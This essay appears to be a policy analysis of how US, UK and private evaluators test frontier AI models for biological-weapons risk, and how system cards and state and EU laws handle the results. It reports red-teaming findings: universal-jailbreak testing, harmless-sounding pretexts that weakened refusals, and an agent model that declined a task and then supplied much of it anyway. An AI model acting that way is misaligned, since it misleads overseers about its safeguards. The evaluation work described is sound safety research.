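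Under that narrower approach, the government might test perhaps a dozen models and skip the CRISPR software. This is much easier to defend than testing every chem-bio model. CSIS recommended that CAISI test the most advanced design tools. It also wants Congress to fund NIST and CAISI for their biosecurity work.

### The case for caution

Many developers of these models are academics, and the dispute over AlphaFold 3 showed how strongly academics object to restrictions. A compulsory test before release would be a bigger burden for a university group with one grant than for Google DeepMind. It could also delay useful research if only a few people at the center could run it.

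The National Academies likewise warned against unnecessarily restricting biological research and asked officials to distinguish what a tool can do from what its user intends. Another paper from the Belfer Center warns that excessive regulation could slow American biomedical and AI innovation, but that weak regulation could permit catastrophic misuse.

Public evidence of misuse also mostly concerns chatbots. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that might have supported biological weapons development, though it didn't consider them evidence of an imminent threat. Bettelheim and Owens describe a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which respondents saw AI's main danger as lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. Both findings support the governments' decision to test chatbots first.

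A low number of misuse reports is weaker evidence of safety for open biological design tools than for models like Anthropic's. Anthropic can see what its customers ask and report suspicious cases, while the developer of a downloadable model usually can't see how people use it. There would therefore probably be few reports about open design tools even if people were misusing them.

Another objection is that nobody has agreed what a government should do with the results. Experts told Teran that researchers have produced many evaluations without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. If a protein model scored 0.6 on viral data, a tester would have no agreed basis for telling the developer to withhold the weights. The government should decide what limit to set and how to act on results before making tests mandatory, so that developers can prepare.

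Other controls might also do more good for the money. When *Science* published the phage study, Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, also of Johns Hopkins, called for a legal requirement to screen orders for synthetic genetic material. Screening covers designs from every model, including models people have already downloaded, although it can miss new designs. Testing design models could show screening companies what kinds of sequence they might miss.

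Controlled access is another option. In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, proposed a framework with four risk levels for biological tools, each with its own checks on users. A group of academics proposed five levels for biological data the following month. Both schemes would leave most tools and data open, but assigning each new model to a level would require some way of testing it.

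The arguments for caution are convincing against compulsory tests for every biological model, but much less convincing against voluntary tests for the few models that cause the most concern. The center could start with unreleased successors to the red-rated tools, cover the testing costs for academic groups, and agree with each developer in advance which results would delay publication. Even a few such tests would give both governments their first public evidence on whether the available methods work.

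## Whether government biological testing gives independent assurance

A government test gives the public assurance when someone independent of the developer uses it to make a justified public claim about the model. Readers need to know the result, what the testers tried, and whether their methods would have caught a problem. Financial auditors already do this kind of work for company accounts, signing a public opinion after examining bank statements that shareholders never see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, since many details of a model should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret.

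Assurance about biological risk depends on six conditions:

- Access: testers get the model before release, for long enough to do the work, and with its safeguards removed when they want to measure capability.
- Independence: the developer doesn't choose the testers, set the questions or control what they publish.
- Competence: the testers know enough about both biology and AI.
- Valid measures: the results are evidence about real harm.
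- Publication: the testers state what they did, what they found and how sure they are.
- Consequences: someone has decided in advance what follows from a bad result, and has the power to make it happen.

### How the two institutes do on each condition

| Condition | US center | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Good with five developers, but voluntary | Very good in at least one case, but voluntary |
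| Independence | Public money, but a mandate to help industry | Public money, but reliant on companies' goodwill |
| Competence | Small, with help from other agencies | Strong |
| Valid measures | Published biology tests cover research questions and willingness to answer | Wider range, including studies with beginners |
| Publication | No pre-release biology results since 2024 | General trends, without model names |
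| Consequences | None tied to a biological result | None tied to a biological result |

The institutes do best on access. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could attack others separately. UK AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different dangerous requests. Nobody with an ordinary account could have tested the safeguards so thoroughly, but OpenAI decided what to share and wrote the public description of the testing.

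The two institutes are only partly independent of AI developers. They do not need the developers' money, but they rely on them for access to models, which gives both institutes a reason to avoid public disputes. The US center also has a mandate to help industry, so a harsh finding about an American model's biological risks would be awkward for it.

The US center can partly make up for its small size by borrowing weapons expertise from other agencies, which private testers can't do. No existing benchmark reliably predicts what a person could do in a laboratory, so validity is a problem for every tester. The institutes' biggest shortcomings are that they publish too little of their testing and that their findings have too few consequences.

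### What developers report about government tests

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing the model's abilities, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. If a government biological test had influenced a release, the card would be a natural place to report that influence.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists evaluations by both CAISI and UK AISI in its section on hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a UK AISI section on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. The institute reported numerical results from four tests. It also said that it had limited time, couldn't complete its tests of the model as an agent, and was making no claim about how easy the model was to monitor overall. This is quite a good example of how to report government results. However, in the card's section on biological capabilities, SecureBio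 is the only outside evaluator with its own results.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, came out two days earlier. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. Its list of biological evaluations includes tests it developed with SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science and Dyno Therapeutics, but none by a government. Anthropic also says that outside evaluators contribute to its launch decisions, but this general statement doesn't show whether any government advised it on biology.

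The governments may still have tested both models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers share many details of their evaluations with bodies such as national AI safety institutes. But readers can't learn from these biology sections whether a government test took place, how long it lasted, what the company shared for it, or whether it changed the release.

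The cards explain only decisions that the companies made themselves. In 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" risk for biology and chemistry, which meant adding safeguards. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a beginner. OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way, and later Astra.

OpenAI also chose the tests and set the thresholds for Astra, and its scoring method determined whether the model crossed one of them. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, the model scored 63.3%, below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, because a model may know something it declines to explain, and the score rose to 90%. That was the cautious choice, but a less cautious developer could have stopped at 63.3% and reported that its model was below the threshold.

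OpenAI has a higher threshold, "Critical", for models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or that could complete the whole process without human help. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four current tests for the Critical level. OpenAI set three of those indicative thresholds partly through a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that setting them was difficult.

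Anthropic had to make a similar judgment about whether its model could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. It decided, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could not. It had called the same decision for the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

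Part of the evidence on Mythos 5.1 came from small expert panels. Two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero. With so few people, choosing a different chemist could change the result. In a review of Anthropic's decision, MCNAIR urged the company to expand its studies with people, develop new tests with third parties and carry out independent risk assessments. A government could provide this kind of second opinion, which would be most useful in cases like these.

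### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

A private evaluator has already published much of what the governments leave out. The nonprofit SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its report is more informative than the US and UK institutes' 2024 report on o1 in several ways:

| | SecureBio on GPT-5.5 | The institutes on o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 to 9 April | "Limited period" |
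| Safeguards | Biological content filter off, trained refusals still on | Some final safeguards missing |
| Biology scores | Numbers, many with margins of error | Bar charts with error bars |
| Comparison with experts | Share of experts the model outscored | Described in words |
| View of the risk | Help for experts planning something sophisticated remains a critical concern | Uncertain how the abilities translate into risk |

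GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. No expert who took the test scored higher, although experts often answered only some of the questions. On another test of very rare knowledge, only one expert beat the model, and that expert had answered two questions.

Three biologists also spent 22 hours in total talking to the model. They found that it usually kept to general concepts when a request became dangerous, but that a harmless-sounding reason for the request could sometimes weaken its refusals. This was a modest effort of about seven hours each, and UK AISI's experts had needed more than seven hours for a single jailbreak of one well-defended model.

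SecureBio's most useful finding was that the model, when tested as an agent, sometimes declined a task and offered a safer alternative, but then included much of what the original request had asked for. Testers who only counted refusals would have recorded these responses as successes for the safeguards.

In its assessment, SecureBio didn't systematically test whether jailbreaks would work. It also couldn't judge how well the released product would refuse, because the filter was off. Refusals were so common on one set of agent tasks that the team could conclude little about the model's ability there. The report doesn't disclose who paid for the work or whether OpenAI reviewed the text before publication.

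Some of this improved with later models. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the team also had a "railfree" version of the model, and for Astra it had a version without biological refusals and two with safeguards. Readers of the Astra card can also compare the developer's result with an outsider's on the same virology test. OpenAI reported 55.8%, or 63.1% if every refusal counts as correct, so the model refused about 7.3% of the questions. SecureBio reported 57.8% after leaving refusals out. Applying SecureBio's method to OpenAI's figures gives:

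55.8 / (100 - 7.3) = about 60%

The two results are only about 2 points apart, so OpenAI is unlikely to have badly understated the model's knowledge. A government could do the same check cheaply, and its result would be more credible because governments don't have AI developers as clients.

SecureBio isn't fully independent of the system it evaluates. It wrote the virology test that both OpenAI and Anthropic use, helped build Anthropic's long virology tasks, and worked with UK AISI on copying biological tools. If SecureBio has overlooked a route to serious harm, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI could overlook it too. A government with its own tests and classified intelligence would be a useful check against such shared oversights.

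### What follows a bad result

OpenAI had no obligation to act on SecureBio's findings. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* complains that evaluators' access varies between developers, that companies often decide what evaluators may test, and that nothing ensures companies respond to the results. SecureBio has an interest in the issue because it wants the government to require independent biological evaluations of every model it buys or deploys. The complaint still seems fair, and it applies to the government institutes too.

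The US government can stop a release by other means, as it showed with Claude Fable in 2026. Officials feared that users would get past the model's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. According to SecureBio, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and the company withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted the restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them. Third Way, a Washington think tank, notes that the administration didn't explain why it lifted the restrictions or what made the model safe.

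Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that the voluntary testing order of June 2026 had in practice created a licensing system in which nobody, apparently including the administration, knew the requirements. Testing under such a system has consequences, but it gives the public very little assurance. Without a standard, developers can't prepare, and the public can't tell whether a restriction reflects evidence, politics or panic. The problem would probably be worse in biology, where risks are harder to demonstrate than in hacking.

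The alternative is to agree on triggers early. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, describes a night in 2023 when bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. The team had already decided that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency. They found no evidence of it, so Panjabi advised against alerting the president.

Panjabi wants similar triggers for AI, such as evidence that someone without advanced training used a model to solve laboratory problems that once required an expert. Independent evaluators would look for such evidence before a model's release. The White House Accord on Superintelligence, which President Trump and leaders of several large AI companies signed in October 2026, calls for independent assessments. But it is voluntary and largely leaves companies to decide which safeguards they need and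 when a risk is serious enough to act on.

### The case for secrecy and voluntary access

The present system has a reasonable defense, in part because publication can spread hazards. OpenAI, for instance, developed three detailed scenarios of biological misuse to test its safeguards and showed them only to selected outsiders. Publishing them would help attackers. Even a score alone could be dangerous if attackers could use it to identify the company with the weakest safeguards.

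Governments have good reason to keep the questions secret and to delay some results until a company has fixed the problem, but not to hide that a test took place. SecureBio published its test dates, access terms and scores without publishing its dangerous questions. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report how safeguards perform for each category of biological risk, how often they block harmless requests, and how easily people can bypass them. It also recommends separate reports for each major way of offering a model, because a version for verified scientists may have weaker safeguards than the public one. Governments could publish most of this information without teaching anyone how to make a weapon.

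A second argument is that voluntary access brings better cooperation. A company forced to admit inspectors might give them only an ordinary account and refer their questions to lawyers. UK AISI got custom engineering work and a view of OpenAI's internal monitors, which would be hard to specify in a law. This is a real advantage, but a company with alarming results has the most to lose from sharing them, so voluntary cooperation is least reliable when it is most needed. A law could guarantee a minimum level of access, and willing companies could still offer more.

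The best argument for governments running tests and keeping the details secret is that intelligence agencies have classified knowledge about terrorists and foreign weapons programs that no private evaluator has. Governments could still publish a statement such as "We tested this version for three weeks with its refusals removed. It gave beginners little more help than older models on the tasks we consider important. Our confidence is moderate." Nobody could build a weapon from that statement. The public would have to trust the testers' choice of tasks, but a legislative committee with security clearance could check it.

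### What the law adds

Four sets of rules require companies to do more than they would have to under a purely voluntary system.

| Rules | Outside evaluation | On biology |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Companies disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but needn't use any | Risk assessments cover expert-level help with biological weapons |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No annual independent audit | Biological weapons are among the severe harms covered |
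| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Depends on what the auditors examine |
| The EU's code of practice | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Biological weapons are part of one of four risks that signatories must assess |

California's law mainly improves what developers publish. A large developer has to publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks when it releases a new frontier model, and it may not make materially false statements about those risks. A materially false statement about biological risk in a system card could therefore violate the law. But a developer can comply while disclosing that it used no outside evaluators. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to face these duties. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations,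 so it doesn't cover Evo 2, which used far fewer.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Quick reports are useful when a company can repair the failure in its model's safeguards. But they are a poor substitute for testing, because the most feared biological incidents are irreversible.

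Illinois goes further, with a law that the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. How much this adds on biology will depend on what the auditors do. An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own safety framework could confirm that, for Astra, OpenAI ran its four laboratory-knowledge tests and applied its thresholds, but wouldn't assess whether 80% was the right threshold or whether the questions were any good. An auditor who could rerun the tests and add new ones would provide much better evidence. An annual audit may also come months after a model's release.

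The EU comes closest to requiring outside tests of biological risk. Companies can sign its code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for each major risk, and must give the evaluators adequate access, time and information. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot in biology because few organizations test models for biological risk.

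The AI Act also gives the European Commission powers that the US center and UK AISI lack. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, demand access to it, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. Companies send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, but the public gets a summary at most.

Virginia is studying a voluntary form of outside auditing. According to SecureBio, a 2026 state law directed a commission to examine whether expert bodies could test AI systems against safety benchmarks and give a seal of approval to those that pass. A seal would be easy for customers to understand, but one for general safety could hide a weak result on biology.

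### Licensed private auditors

The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* contains the most developed American proposal, which builds on an idea by the economist Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set safety outcomes and license private firms to enforce them. Developers would have to pay for audits and red-teaming, and the auditors could impose requirements and fines.

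Developers would fund this system without choosing or directly paying their own auditors. If a company can choose among five auditors, each has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may soon have no clients. That reason largely disappears if a public body assigns the auditors and pays them from a common fund. The report compares auditors chosen by developers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. It also recommends high pay for auditors, limits on taking jobs at companies they have audited, and lighter requirements for developers whose models pose less risk.

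For biology, the auditors would check safeguards such as trained refusals, removal of dangerous knowledge, jailbreak defenses, and monitoring. NIST and the US center would write the technical standards. The center would then define what counts as a good test and do less testing itself, which may suit its small budget.

The report describes several alternatives. Under compulsory insurance, safer companies would pay lower premiums, but insurers have little data for pricing a rare catastrophe, and a court might struggle to decide who was responsible. Direct government licensing would give officials the clearest power to refuse a release, but Congress would probably have to authorize it, and the agency would compete with AI companies for the same scarce experts. Technical standards are easier to update than laws, but they aren't binding on their own.

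Licensed auditors look like the best of these options for independence and consequences. They would help less with publication unless the license required them to publish their conclusions, which the proposal should specify. They would also face the same problem of finding valid measures. NIST's drafts let developers decide how much uplift is dangerous, so until the center sets a limit, even an auditor who measured uplift perfectly could have no grounds for a fine.
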